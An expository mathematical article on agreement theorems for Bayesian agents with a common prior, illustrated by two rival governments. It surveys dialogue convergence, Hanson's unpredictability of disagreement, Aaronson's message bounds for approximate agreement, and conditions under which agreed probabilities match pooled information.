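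Such dialogues are rare in a technical sense. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if the event and the partitions are fixed and the prior is picked at random from all possible priors, then with probability 1 the agents reach the pooled posterior in a single step. The pooled posterior is the one they would reach by telling each other all their private information. Two of a speaker's cells will almost never give exactly the same posterior, unless it is 0 or 1 in both. The listener can therefore tell from the announcement either which cell the speaker is in or that the speaker is certain, and can work out the pooled posterior in both cases.

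In the nine-state example, making state 4 one part in a thousand more likely than each of the others is enough to shorten the dialogue. B's posterior is then about 0.3336 in {4, 5, 6} but still 0.3333 in {1, 2, 3}. If B announces 0.3333, A immediately knows B's cell and moves to 1/3. But the two posteriors differ only in the fourth decimal place. If A and B round to whole percentages, both of B's cells give 33 per cent and the longer dialogue returns. Rounding is common in practice, as are priors that treat several possibilities as equally likely, so the result gives little reason to expect short conversations.

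### Why nobody can announce the next disagreement

In the eight-state dialogue, B answers A with a lower number three times in a row, yet A could never have told B in advance that B's next estimate would be lower. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) proves this for any two agents with a common prior.

Let X be A's current estimate, and let Z be A's current expectation of the estimate B will have at some later time. Hanson's theorem is that if it is common knowledge between A now and B later that Z ≥ X, then Z = X. The same holds for Z ≤ X.

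The proof resembles Aumann's. Over the relevant cell M of the meet, X and Y both average to P(E | M). So does Z, because it is A's expectation of Y. Z − X therefore averages to zero over M, and if it is never negative there, it must be zero throughout M.

A can still predict the disagreement privately. In the nine-state example, A's estimate is 1/2, and before anyone speaks A knows that B's is 1/3. Suppose A now says, "Your estimate will be lower than mine." A would have grounds to say this only in states 1 to 4, so B would learn that the state is one of those four. B's estimate would then be 1/3 in states 1 to 3 and 1 in state 4. Given what A knows, the first case has probability 3/4 and the second 1/4, so A expects B's estimate to be

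3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

This is A's own estimate. A's forecast was correct for B's estimate before B heard the forecast, but A can't expect it to remain correct afterward.

People often make such forecasts in ordinary arguments. Two colleagues who have disagreed about a policy for years can tell each other which of them will be more optimistic at their next meeting, and they are usually right. If they can do this reliably, they do not share a prior, do not update by conditioning, or are not reporting their honest estimates, but the forecast alone does not show which.

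Hanson notes that his theorem holds at any point in a conversation, even if the agents keep receiving new private information. Such information can stop the standard protocol from ever settling. He therefore considers his result easier to test than theorems about how a conversation ends, though still far from easy.

### Convergence with infinitely many states

The proof that the dialogue ends relies on counting cells, so it does not work if there are infinitely many. A different argument uses an outsider who knows the prior and both partitions but hears only the announcements. After A announces r, A's posterior is r in every state of the public set S, so P(E | S) = r. B will next announce B's posterior, whose average over S is also P(E | S). The outsider's expected value for B's announcement is therefore r, the number A just announced.

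In the eight-state example, A first announces 2/3. B then announces 1/3 in states 1 to 7 and 1 in state 8. States 1 to 7 together have probability 1/2, as does state 8, so B's announcement averages 2/3.

In general, let G_t be the public information after t announcements and r_t the announcement at step t. Then

r_t = P(E | G_t) and E[r_{t+1} | G_t] = r_t.

The announcements form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability 1, by a standard theorem of probability, and the announcements stay between 0 and 1. A's and B's announcements alternate in the sequence, so both converge to the same number.

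The argument also works with infinitely many states or cells if we replace averages over cells with the general definition of conditional expectation. L. T. Nielsen extended the convergence result to such models in 1984. The agents may now approach a shared number without ever reaching it, but the rivals don't need exact agreement. If the costs of fighting are positive, their estimates will, with probability 1, eventually be close enough that both would accept some lottery.

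### What a rational dialogue can look like

The martingale property restricts what happens on average over many dialogues, but hardly restricts any single one. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite list of probabilities could be the opening of a standard-protocol dialogue between two ideal Bayesians with a common prior, except that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must immediately announce the same. So an agent could be 99.9999 per cent sure of something and, at its next turn, equally sure of the opposite.

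The dialogue is constructed backwards, starting from the final announcements. To produce the announcements 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, the construction begins with two states, one with weight 3/4 where the event happens and one with weight 1/4 where it does not. Agents who know only that the state is one of these two both give the event probability 3/4. The next step adds a third state with weight 2 where the event does not happen. The first speaker cannot distinguish it from the other two, and so announces 0.75/3 = 1/4. The second speaker can distinguish it, and announces 3/4 if the true state is one of the original two. This rules out the added state, where the second speaker would have announced 0, so the first speaker moves to 3/4.

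To put another number at the front of the list, the construction adds new states to each of the second agent's cells, weighted so that every cell gives that number as the posterior. That agent now speaks first and reveals nothing, because the announcement is the same in every cell. The other agent would be certain of the answer in all the new states, so any reply other than 0 or 1 rules them out, and the dialogue continues as before.

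In one example, the announcements are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. The agents appear to agree from the beginning, but then both move to 3/4. Equal announcements therefore do not prove that a dialogue has finished. The agents must also have common knowledge that neither can learn anything more from the other's number.

The construction also covers conversations with an expert, someone whose estimate would not change even if they knew everything the other person knew. The expert repeats one number while the other person's estimate varies before settling on that number. Polemarchakis compares this to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates may lead someone into error on the way to the truth.

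A historian who had only a list of the estimates the rivals exchanged could therefore never prove them irrational, unless one of them had ignored the other's claim to be certain. But this is a weak defence of the rivals, because the theorem guarantees only that some prior and some partitions fit the list, and these may have nothing to do with what the two governments knew. A large collection of dialogues would be better evidence, because if the common prior matches how often things really happen, replies should on average equal the announcements they answer.

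Infinite dialogues face stricter conditions. Di Tillio and colleagues study a version in which both agents announce their posteriors at the same time in every round. They consider sequences of announcements that stay at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and dialogues whose complete information has positive prior probability. Two such sequences can come from agents with a common prior if and only if they meet two conditions:

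- The changes in each agent's own announcements have a finite sum, ignoring their signs.
- The gaps between the two agents' announcements have a finite sum over all rounds.

Two agents' estimates can therefore converge even if the agents have no common prior. In one example, the first agent's estimates fall towards about 0.307 and the second agent's rise towards the same number. From the second round on, the gaps between them are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of these gaps grows without limit, so the agents cannot have a common prior. If the gap had halved in each round, the two sequences could have come from agents with a common prior.

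Any two sequences of announced probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can come from a common prior, but only in a state that has probability zero under that prior.

This test needs only the announcements, while other tests for a common prior require a full description of what the agents know and believe. But nobody can complete the test, because every finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior.

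### Three or more agents

The proof for two agents needs little change for larger groups if everyone hears every announcement. Once a full round of announcements rules out no states, all the posteriors are common knowledge and therefore equal. Private messages are harder to analyse because the other agents don't hear them.

In 1990, Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki showed that agents who announce their posteriors to one other agent at a time still reach consensus if the pattern of messages is *fair*, meaning roughly that everyone keeps hearing from everyone else, either directly or through others. Messages may even travel in one direction around a ring, from A to B to C and back to A.

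With finite partitions, the agents eventually stop learning anything new. Let X be a sender's posterior at that stage, Y the listener's, and 1_E a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The listener knows X, so

E[XY] = E[X·1_E] = E[X²],

and therefore

E[(Y − X)²] = E[Y²] − E[X²].

The left side cannot be negative, so the average squared posterior never falls from a sender to a listener. It must return to its starting value after going around the ring, so it cannot rise either. Every difference is therefore zero, and all three posteriors are equal.

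This argument works for probabilities, but agents may instead announce decisions, or statements such as "I don't know". *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) covers such messages without assuming probabilities or limiting the number of states. The result requires the rule that turns information into messages to be sufficiently regular. Each agent's messages must also be able to reach every other agent, directly or indirectly, and anyone who receives a message from another agent must send one back. Krasucki (1996) found similar conditions for finite models. With infinitely many states, the dialogue may have to continue after infinitely many rounds.

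Crescenzi's example has three people and a state that can be any positive whole number. Ann and Carol each exchange messages only with Bob. Each person can announce the true state if they know it, and otherwise must say that they don't. The true state is 4. Ann and Bob each know that it is 3 or 4, and Carol knows that it is a multiple of 4. If they pooled their information, they would all know the state at once.

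Under the protocol, all three say "I don't know" in every finite round. Each round lets someone rule out what another person would have known in some distant state, but even after infinitely many rounds, none of them knows the answer. Carol deduces that the state is 4 only after a second infinite series of rounds. She tells Bob in the next round, and he tells Ann in the one after that.

No real conversation could go on this long, and Crescenzi doesn't claim practical relevance for it. He attributes the length to how little each message can express. The rivals would have a similar problem if they only told a mediator whether they were ready to settle, instead of announcing their probabilities.

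Private messages can also leave the agents without common knowledge of what the others last announced, even if the pattern is fair. *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* shows this for agents who talk in pairs, contrary to earlier claims. Its remedy is for each agent to pass on the most recent announcement it knows of from everyone else, along with its own. For example, a mediator who meets A and B separately would give each of them the other's latest estimate as well as the mediator's own.

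## How many messages approximate agreement takes

The rivals' dialogues were short because the examples had only a few states. The only general limit so far is the number of cells in the smaller partition, which is of little use for governments because they know a great deal. In *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, a talk to other computer scientists, Aaronson (2004) recalls first conjecturing that two people might have to exchange nearly as many bits as they knew, even to agree approximately. He thought this would explain why honest and rational people disagree, but he then proved that approximate agreement doesn't require exchanging that many bits.

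### From exact to approximate agreement

Suppose A and B each have a private string of n bits. They can always agree exactly by sharing all of it, which takes 2n bits, and sometimes they cannot do it with fewer. For example, let x measure A's strength and y measure B's weakness. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 2^n. Given both numbers, A's chance of winning is (x + y)/2^(n+1).

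A knows x and has an average guess ŷ for y, while B knows y and has an average guess x̂ for x. Their estimates are equal only if x − x̂ = y − ŷ. For a given y, this equation can hold for at most one of the values of x consistent with the messages so far. The messages must therefore identify both numbers to guarantee exact agreement.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks for less. Let a_t and b_t be the two agents' estimates after message t. They *(ε, δ)-agree* if

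P(|a_t − b_t| > ε) ≤ δ,

where P is the common prior. Their estimates are then within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson considers this more fundamental than exact agreement. If any two people could talk for an hour about the chance of a large rise in sea level and end up within 1/4 of each other three times out of four, he says, the world would be a remarkably different place.

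The rivals also need only approximate agreement. If ε equals their combined costs of fighting, (ε, δ)-agreement means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some lottery is acceptable to both.

### The bound of 1/(δε²) messages

Let A and B follow the standard protocol, with A speaking first, and let r_t be the estimate announced in message t.

1. Suppose A has just sent message t. A's estimate is still r_t. B has updated on the message, and B's new estimate is r_(t+1), the number that B will announce next. The gap between them is therefore |r_(t+1) − r_t|. The same holds with A and B swapped.
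2. The announcements form a martingale, so the expected value of r_(t+1), given the messages so far, is r_t. It follows that E[r_(t+1)²] = E[r_t²] + E[(r_(t+1) − r_t)²].
3. If A and B do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, the gap exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. The mean squared gap is then greater than δε².
4. Until they agree, each message therefore raises the mean squared estimate by more than δε². Every estimate lies between 0 and 1, so this quantity cannot exceed 1, and they must (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

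Aaronson compares the announcements to a random walk. While the agents disagree, the announced number moves up or down by about ε each time, with no tendency in either direction. Such a walk takes about 1/ε² steps to reach 0 or 1, where the agents have nothing left to disagree about.

The proof does not use the number of bits n, so the bound is the same whether each agent has a page of notes or a national archive.

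The constant is also easy to improve. If the event has prior probability p, the mean squared estimate starts at p² or more, and it never exceeds p because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It can therefore rise by at most p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so 1/(4δε²) messages are enough.

The eight-state dialogue illustrates the quantities in the proof. Whenever A and B disagree there, their estimates differ by exactly 1/3. The table gives averages over all eight states, weighted by the prior.

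| Messages sent | Mean square of the latest announcement | Probability that A and B still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 0.653 | 1/16 |
| 6 | 0.660 | 1/32 |
| 7 | 0.663 | 0 |

Each rise in the middle column equals (1/3)² times the probability of disagreement in the row above. With δ = 0.05 and any ε below 1/3, the rivals (ε, δ)-agree after six messages.

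### How long the rivals would have to talk

Suppose the rivals' combined costs of fighting are 0.2 and they accept a 5 per cent risk that the talks fail. Then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and Aaronson's bound is 1/(0.05 × 0.2²) = 500 messages. If the combined costs are 0.1, as in most of the examples so far, the bound is 2,000. The improved constant reduces these bounds to 125 and 500.

Halving the costs of war quadruples the bound, while halving the acceptable risk of failure doubles it. Rivals who would lose little by fighting may therefore need to talk longest, because their estimates have to be closer together before both would accept any lottery.

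These are worst cases, and the dialogues worked through so far ended much sooner.

The bound is useful only for agents who know a lot. If two agents each know only the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, they can share everything they know in 40 bits and don't need to exchange hundreds of probabilities. A fair comparison also has to count the bits in each message, because a probability can have infinitely many digits.

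### Messages of two bits

To limit the length of the messages, Aaronson adds an imaginary observer, Charlie, who has the common prior and hears every message but has no private information, so A and B can both calculate his current estimate. The speaker says "high" if their own estimate is larger than Charlie's by more than ε/4, "low" if it is smaller by more than ε/4, and "medium" otherwise. Two bits are enough to encode the three words.

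In the nine-state example, Charlie starts at 2/9. If ε = 0.1 and the true state is 1, the rivals' conversation goes as follows:

| Speaker | Speaker's estimate | Charlie's estimate before the message | Message | Charlie's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/3 | 2/9 | high | 1/3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | high | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | low | 1/3 |
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | medium | 1/3 |

The words rule out the same states as the exact numbers did. In larger examples they usually convey less information, but Aaronson proves that order 1/(δε²) messages are still enough.

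The proof tracks the mean squares of three estimates, A's, B's and Charlie's. Suppose A's and B's estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, and it is A's turn. Then at least one of the two estimates must differ from Charlie's by more than ε/2 with probability at least δ/2.

If it is A, then A says "high" or "low" at least that often. Each time, Charlie's estimate moves by more than ε/4, so Charlie's mean square rises by more than δε²/32. If it is B, then either B remains far enough from Charlie that B's next message has a similar effect, or A's message must already have brought B and Charlie closer together, so at least one of their estimates has moved.

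In all of these cases, each message from A produces a rise of at least δε²/512. The three mean squares can rise by 3 in total, so A sends at most 3 × 512/(δε²) messages. B sends as many, so the total is at most 3,072/(δε²). For the rivals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 6 million messages.

Aaronson says he did not try to optimise the constant, and another protocol in the same paper gives a much smaller total. In that protocol, the agents round their estimates and add a little random noise, which he introduces so that agents with limited computing power can imitate the dialogue. It takes at most 2/(δε²) messages. For these rivals, that means at most 4,000 messages of 12 bits each, or 48,000 bits, which is about two or three pages of plain text. The protocol is therefore guaranteed to need less communication than pooling for any two governments whose relevant files are longer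 than that.

### What every protocol must spend

Both agents generally have to speak. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, A knows only x, B knows only y, and both want to estimate (2x + y)/3. If only A speaks, B can learn the exact answer, but A still doesn't know y, so A's estimate is off by 1/6.

Aaronson's lower bound on the number of bits uses the earlier example, where A's chance of winning is (x + y)/2^(n+1). Suppose A has sent t bits, so that B has heard one of 2^t possible sequences. A sequence with probability p_i leaves 2^n·p_i possible values of x. The agents' estimates are within ε of each other only if x lies in a window containing about 4ε·2^n values. Given that sequence, they therefore agree with probability at most 4ε/p_i. Averaging over the sequences gives at most

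Σ p_i · (4ε/p_i) = 4ε·2^t.

This has to be at least 1 − δ, so A must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. The same is true of B. In this example the agents can come close to the minimum by sending the leading digits of their numbers.

For the rivals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is two bits from each side. Based on these results, the best protocol could need anywhere from 4 to 48,000 bits in the worst case.

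### Where the standard protocol is slow

The standard protocol does sometimes need almost 1/ε² messages. In Aaronson's example, A knows the facts x_1, …, x_n and B knows y_1, …, y_n. Each fact is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and A's chance of winning is

1/2 + 2ε(x_1 + x_1y_1 + y_1x_2 + x_2y_2 + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Apart from x_1, no fact helps either side by itself. Its effect depends on the facts next to it, much as the value of A's bombers might depend on B's air defences, and the value of those defences on A's missiles.

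At first A's estimate is 1/2 + 2εx_1 and B's is 1/2, if we ignore the cut-offs. A's announcement reveals x_1. B now knows both x_1 and y_1, so B's estimate includes the term x_1y_1, which A cannot yet evaluate. B's announcement reveals y_1 and lets A evaluate y_1x_2 as well. Each message thus removes a disagreement of 2ε and creates another of the same size, until the agents have told each other everything.

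For a fixed δ, Aaronson can make this last for order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages before the cut-offs interfere, but the constant is small. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, his construction gives a dialogue of about 26 messages, while the upper bound is 20,000. With ε = 0.1 it gives no dialogue, so it does not show that the rivals would need a long one.

This construction requires a different event for each ε. He also sketches a version that uses one event for many values of ε, where the standard protocol needs at least order 1/ε^(2−γ) messages for any chosen γ between 0 and 1.

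In the talk, Aaronson conjectured that no protocol ever beats the standard one, but the paper argues that an *attenuated protocol* does so in these examples. The standard protocol sends bits without added noise and then stops, which leaves a disagreement of 2ε. Aaronson instead makes the bits gradually noisier. For each i up to k = 8 ln(2/δ), A sends x_i but replaces it with a random bit with probability i/k, and B does the same with y_i. All of A's bits go into one message and all of B's into another. With δ = 0.05, each side sends about 30 bits, however small ε is.

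Aaronson calculates that the fading leaves k disagreements of 2ε/k each, with random signs. These mostly cancel, so their sum exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

The calculation appears to be mistaken. It writes both final estimates in terms of the true facts, with less weight on the later ones, but each side has only a noisy copy of the other's facts. If B's copy of x_i is wrong and A's copy of y_i is right, A and B give the term x_iy_i opposite signs. With δ = 1/2, accounting for these errors gives a root-mean-square gap between the final estimates of nearly 5ε, compared with 2ε before anyone spoke.

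Adding the noise more slowly or more quickly would not reduce the root-mean-square gap below 2ε. With the facts listed in the order x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, two neighbouring facts contribute 4ε²(v + w − 2vw) to the mean squared gap, where v and w are the squared correlations between each fact and its noisy copy. This is 4ε² times the probability that two independent coins, with chances v and w of landing heads, land differently. The term x_1, which needs no fact from B, is represented by an extra coin at the start of the list that always lands heads. The facts that nobody sends have v = 0, so their coins always land tails. Somewhere in between, two neighbouring coins must differ, so the probabilities add up to at least 1 and the mean squared gap is at least 4ε². The advantage of the attenuated protocol is therefore in doubt, although the slow dialogue is not affected.

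### Whether later work has closed the gap

Aaronson left open whether there are cases where every protocol needs on the order of 1/ε or 1/ε² bits, and whether the number of messages in the two-bit protocol must grow as δ shrinks. Nobody seems to have settled either question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes his paper as the exception in an area with little work.

Later results mostly extend Aaronson's upper bound to new settings. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) extends it to other measures of disagreement, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to ratios between probabilities. Two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10^−10 and 10^−2 almost agree by Aaronson's measure, the difference between their probabilities, but are far apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the rivals, the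 difference is the right measure, because they compare it with the costs of fighting.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains the bound of 1/(δε²) without assuming that the agents are Bayesian. The agents only need to be calibrated in a way that takes account of each other's last message. For Bayesians agreeing on d numbers at once, such as the chances of victory, defeat and stalemate, the paper proves a bound of 3d/(δε²) messages.

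They also prove a bound of 3/(2δε) + 1 messages for Bayesians who announce only the action they think best. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 301 messages instead of 2,000. The proof tracks the expected payoff instead of the mean squared estimate, so each message contributes order δε rather than δε². But agreement here means only that each agent thinks the other's recommended action is within ε of the best one, so their probabilities may still be far apart. The result also assumes that both agents want the same outcome, so it could apply to two advisers to one government but not to A and B.

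In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) claims that N agents who must agree on M questions need at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits in some cases. With two agents and one question, this gives the same logarithm as Aaronson's result. The factor N² is doubtful because the proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, even though one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, the agents estimate a sum of their private numbers. They could pass a rounded running total from one to the next and then send the result back, which takes only about 2N messages.

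### Agreement across a network

Aaronson also gives a bound for groups where each agent talks only to certain others. Let N be the number of agents, and let d be the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The agents repeatedly pass their estimates inward to one chosen agent and back out to everyone else. After on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, every pair (ε, δ)-agrees.

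The proof tracks the smallest mean squared estimate in the group. If two agents disagree, a route of at most 2d links connects them, so the estimates at the two ends of some link must differ by at least 1/(2d) of the difference between the two agents' estimates, in the root-mean-square sense. A message across that link raises the mean square by order δε²/d², where the d² comes from squaring 1/(2d). A few more passes through the network, each taking order N messages, spread the gain to everyone.

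The shape of the network therefore matters a lot. If nine of ten governments exchange messages only with the tenth, the diameter is 2 and Nd² is 40. If the ten can only send messages one way around a ring, the diameter is 9 and Nd² is 810.

The guarantee covers each pair of agents separately. For all pairs to agree within ε simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, one can replace δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by N². Aaronson expects the agents could save time by sending messages in parallel.

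### What the guarantee leaves out

The probability 1 − δ comes from the common prior. If the prior is a poor guide to the world, the true state may be one that both agents consider extremely unlikely, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee agreement. Aaronson suggests reading the result to mean that both agents expect, when the conversation starts, that they will probably agree. He notes that adversaries seldom start an argument with that expectation.

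Even with an accurate prior, agreement can take far longer than the bound in some states. In the eight-state example, the rivals (0.1, 0.05)-agree after six messages. But if the true state is 1, which has a prior probability of about 1 per cent, their estimates still differ by 1/3 at that point and they cannot settle. With 1,000 states in the same pattern, six messages are still enough for (0.1, 0.05)-agreement, but the disagreement in state 1 lasts until message 999.

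Pooling would be much quicker in that state. But Aaronson conjectures that in some cases, every protocol that brings the agents within ε of each other in every state needs on the order of n bits.

Agents can reach approximate agreement and then lose it. In the talk, Aaronson imagines Alice announcing that she is within ε of Bob's opinion and wants to stop. Bob learns something from her wanting to stop, and his updated opinion is no longer within ε of hers.

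They can avoid this by choosing when to stop without looking at their private information. By the proof above, the mean squared gaps after all the messages add up to at most 1, so at least one of the first T gaps has a mean square of at most 1/T. A and B can work out in advance which one, because they know the prior and both partitions. Frongillo and colleagues use a stopping time of this kind. With T = 1/(δε²), it guarantees (ε, δ)-agreement, and stopping at that point reveals nothing about their private information. Aaronson instead has them stop after a random number of messages between 1 and T, which gives the same guarantee if the probability is also taken over the random choice of stopping time.

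Both methods ensure only that the agents probably agree when they stop. They might disagree again if they kept talking. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may take far longer to reach an agreement that no further message can break.

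## Whether an agreed probability lasts and uses what both sides know

Two rivals *agree* if their current posteriors are equal. Their agreement is *lasting* if no further announcement under their protocol would change either posterior. It is *accurate* if their shared posterior equals the pooled posterior, which uses all their private information. The bound of 1/(δε²) messages guarantees neither lasting nor accurate agreement, and even a lasting agreement can leave most of the rivals' information unused.

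### Two coins

Suppose that each rival privately tosses a fair coin, and that A would win a fight if and only if the two coins match. Each rival sees only one coin, and the other is equally likely to match it or not, so both announce a probability of 1/2 that A would win. Neither learns anything about the other's coin from this. The dialogue ends at once with common knowledge that both posteriors are 1/2, even though the two coins together determine the winner.

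This agreement lasts, but it is as inaccurate as an agreed probability can be, since pooling what both sides know always gives a posterior of 0 or 1. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew in 1982 that agreement need not use all the available information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call the two-coin outcome a false consensus.

If fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, both rivals accept any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.45 and 0.55. If they showed each other their coins, A would insist on a chance of at least 0.95 when the coins matched, and B would allow A a chance of at most 0.05 when they differed.

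The rivals can avoid the fight without an accurate probability, however. Neither expects to gain by pooling what they know, because each thinks the coins are as likely to hurt its claim as to help it. The even lottery works as a settlement as long as neither learns more before the draw. But suppose A finds out that B's coin matches its own. Fighting is now worth 0.95 to A and the lottery only 0.5, while B, unaware of what A has learned, still won't agree to give A more than a 0.55 chance. The settlement then holds only if it is enforced, as the model assumes.

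Military plans can work like the two coins. Suppose A can attack in the north or the south, B can station its reserves in the north or the south, and A wins if it attacks where the reserves are not. Neither plan alone helps predict who would win. It is also unrealistic to expect the two sides to pool their plans, because B would move its reserves as soon as it heard A's.

### Information with diminishing returns

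Frongillo and colleagues give a condition that rules out false consensus, which they call *rectangle substitutes*. Let the value of A's information be the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of an estimate. The condition is that A's information is worth no more to someone who already has B's information than to someone who doesn't. It must hold at the start and also after any announcements, each of which leaves some subset of A's cells and some subset of B's. (Such a pair of subsets is a rectangle.)

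The two coins violate the condition badly. Seeing A's coin doesn't reduce the error of someone who has seen neither coin, but it reduces the error of someone who has seen B's coin from 1/4 to zero.

The earlier example of military strength satisfies this condition. A's strength x and B's weakness y are independent, and A's chance of winning is proportional to x + y. Learning x improves an estimate of that chance by the same amount whether or not one knows y, and this remains true however far the announcements have narrowed down x and y.

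Let g be the mean squared gap between the rivals' estimates when they stop talking. Frongillo and colleagues prove that under rectangle substitutes, the mean squared distance between either estimate and the pooled posterior is at most 10(g/4)^(1/3). The proof limits the distance between B's estimate and the pooled posterior as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N intervals no longer than 2/N. If the boundaries are well placed, A's and B's estimates fall in different intervals with probability at most N√g.
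2. Suppose B learns which interval contains A's estimate. B could usually have guessed this, so B's estimate moves by at most N√g in mean square.
3. Now suppose B learns the rest of A's information. For an outsider who knew only A's interval, this would move the estimate by at most 1/N² in mean square, because A's estimate varies only within the interval. By the substitutes condition, it moves B's estimate by no more than that.
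4. The total is at most N√g + 1/N². Choosing N close to g^(−1/6) makes both terms about g^(1/3).

The cube root makes this a weak guarantee in practice. To guarantee that the estimates are within a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from the pooled posterior, the gap between them would have to be below about 0.00006. The tighter constants in the steps above raise that limit only to about 0.0004.

Step 3 is more useful to the rivals because it implies that, if the condition holds, one rounded announcement from each side is enough to get close to the pooled posterior. If A announces only which tenth of the range contains its first estimate, the interval has length 0.1, and B's updated estimate is within 0.05 of the pooled posterior in the same sense. B can do the same for A.

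The condition also makes agreement last, because the mean squared distance between an agent's estimate and the pooled posterior never rises as the agent learns more. Two estimates that are both close to the pooled posterior therefore stay close to each other. If the condition fails by at most δ on average over any division of the states into rectangles, the bound on the squared error rises by only δ.

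### Independent reports about the outcome

Kong and Schoenebeck obtain a similar result for signals that are independent given the outcome. Suppose A will win if and only if a third country joins it, and that country is equally likely to join or stay out. Each rival has a source in the third country's government. A's source is right 80 per cent of the time and B's 75 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated.

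Suppose A's source reports that the country will join and B's reports that it won't. A's posterior is 0.8 and B's is 0.25, so with costs of 0.05 each, no lottery is acceptable to both. When A announces 0.8, B can infer that A's report gives odds of 4 to 1. B multiplies these by the odds of 1 to 3 from B's own report and gets 4 to 3, or a probability of about 0.57. When B announces this, A can work out B's report and moves to the same number, which uses all the information they have. Both rivals can now accept any lottery that gives A a chance between about 0.52 and 0.62.

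Exact announcements achieve this in one round whenever the signals are independent given the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck also cover vaguer announcements. They measure the value of information in bits, where one bit settles a question with even odds. If each of n agents' private information is worth at most ε bits to someone who has heard the conversation, all of it together is worth at most nε bits.

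The proof uses the fact that the value of two signals together is

value of the first + value of the second to someone who knows the first.

When the signals are independent given the outcome, the second term is no larger than the value of the second signal alone. The signals remain independent in this sense after announcements, so the argument applies at any point in the conversation. The bound fails in the two-coin case, where each coin alone gives no information about the outcome but the pair gives one bit.

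The example of the two sources also satisfies rectangle substitutes, because A's report reduces the squared error by 0.09 without B's report and by about 0.056 with it. But neither rectangle substitutes nor independence given the outcome implies the other. Independent strengths that add up satisfy rectangle substitutes but are not independent given the outcome. For the opposite case, suppose a secret weapon exists with probability 1 per cent, and each side has a test that always detects it but has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. One alarm raises the probability to 9 per cent, and two raise it to 50 per cent. The results are independent given whether the weapon exists, but they violate rectangle substitutes because the second test reduces the mean squared error about five times as much as the first.

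Information that violates these conditions may also be harder to obtain from people. Kong and Schoenebeck study a prediction market that pays traders for improving the forecast, where a trader's expected payment equals the number of bits they reveal about the outcome. Suppose Alice can trade both before and after Bob, and each has seen one of the two coins. If Alice reveals her coin first, she earns nothing and Bob earns the full bit, but she can earn it herself by waiting until he has revealed his. If their signals were instead independent given the outcome, she would do best to reveal everything immediately. The model lets traders withhold information but not lie about it.

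### Matching the best simple forecast

Both conditions restrict the prior. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead set a weaker standard than matching the pooled posterior. They compare the agents' agreed estimate with the best forecast in a limited class of formulas that use both sides' information.

The *weak-learning condition* involves three classes of formulas: one using only A's information, one using only B's, and a joint class using both. It requires that whenever a formula in the joint class predicts better than any constant, some formula in A's or B's class also predicts at least slightly better than any constant. Under this condition and some technical limits on the classes, Bayesians who share a prior and reach agreement predict about as well as the best formula in the joint class, whatever that prior is.

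Linear formulas of bounded size meet the condition. For exact and lasting agreement, it is easy to see why they work. Let Y equal 1 if A would win and 0 otherwise, let r be the agreed probability, and let h_A and h_B be any scores based on A's and B's information. Take all averages over the states that are still publicly possible. A's posterior is r in every one of A's remaining cells, so Y − r averages to zero in each of them and E[h_A(Y − r)] = 0. The same holds for h_B, and therefore

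E[(Y − h_A − h_B)²] = E[(Y − r)²] + E[(r − h_A − h_B)²].

The left side is at least E[(Y − r)²], so no forecast that adds a score for A's information to a score for B's has a lower expected squared error than r.

Agreeing on a probability is as good as pooling what both sides know if the rivals' chances depend on adding up each side's tanks, aircraft and troops, but it guarantees very little if they depend on whether A's plan avoids B's reserves. For the two coins, the best sum of scores is the constant 1/2, the probability the rivals agree on anyway.

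Collina and colleagues show that the weak-learning condition is strictly weaker than rectangle substitutes and that it is necessary for their approach. If the two sides' classes and the joint class violate the condition, there are predictions that neither side can improve using its own class, but that a formula in the joint class would improve. The agents also sometimes need more than one announcement each. In one example, the best forecasts from A's information, from B's and from both are all linear, but no way of combining the two separate forecasts matches the joint one.

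### Agreement on the best action

Bedaywi and colleagues measure how much reward people lose when they act on an agreement. In their model, two agents with private observations advise a third who has none, as two intelligence officers might advise their commander. The commander chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. In the agreement protocol, the officers repeatedly announce the action that each currently considers best.

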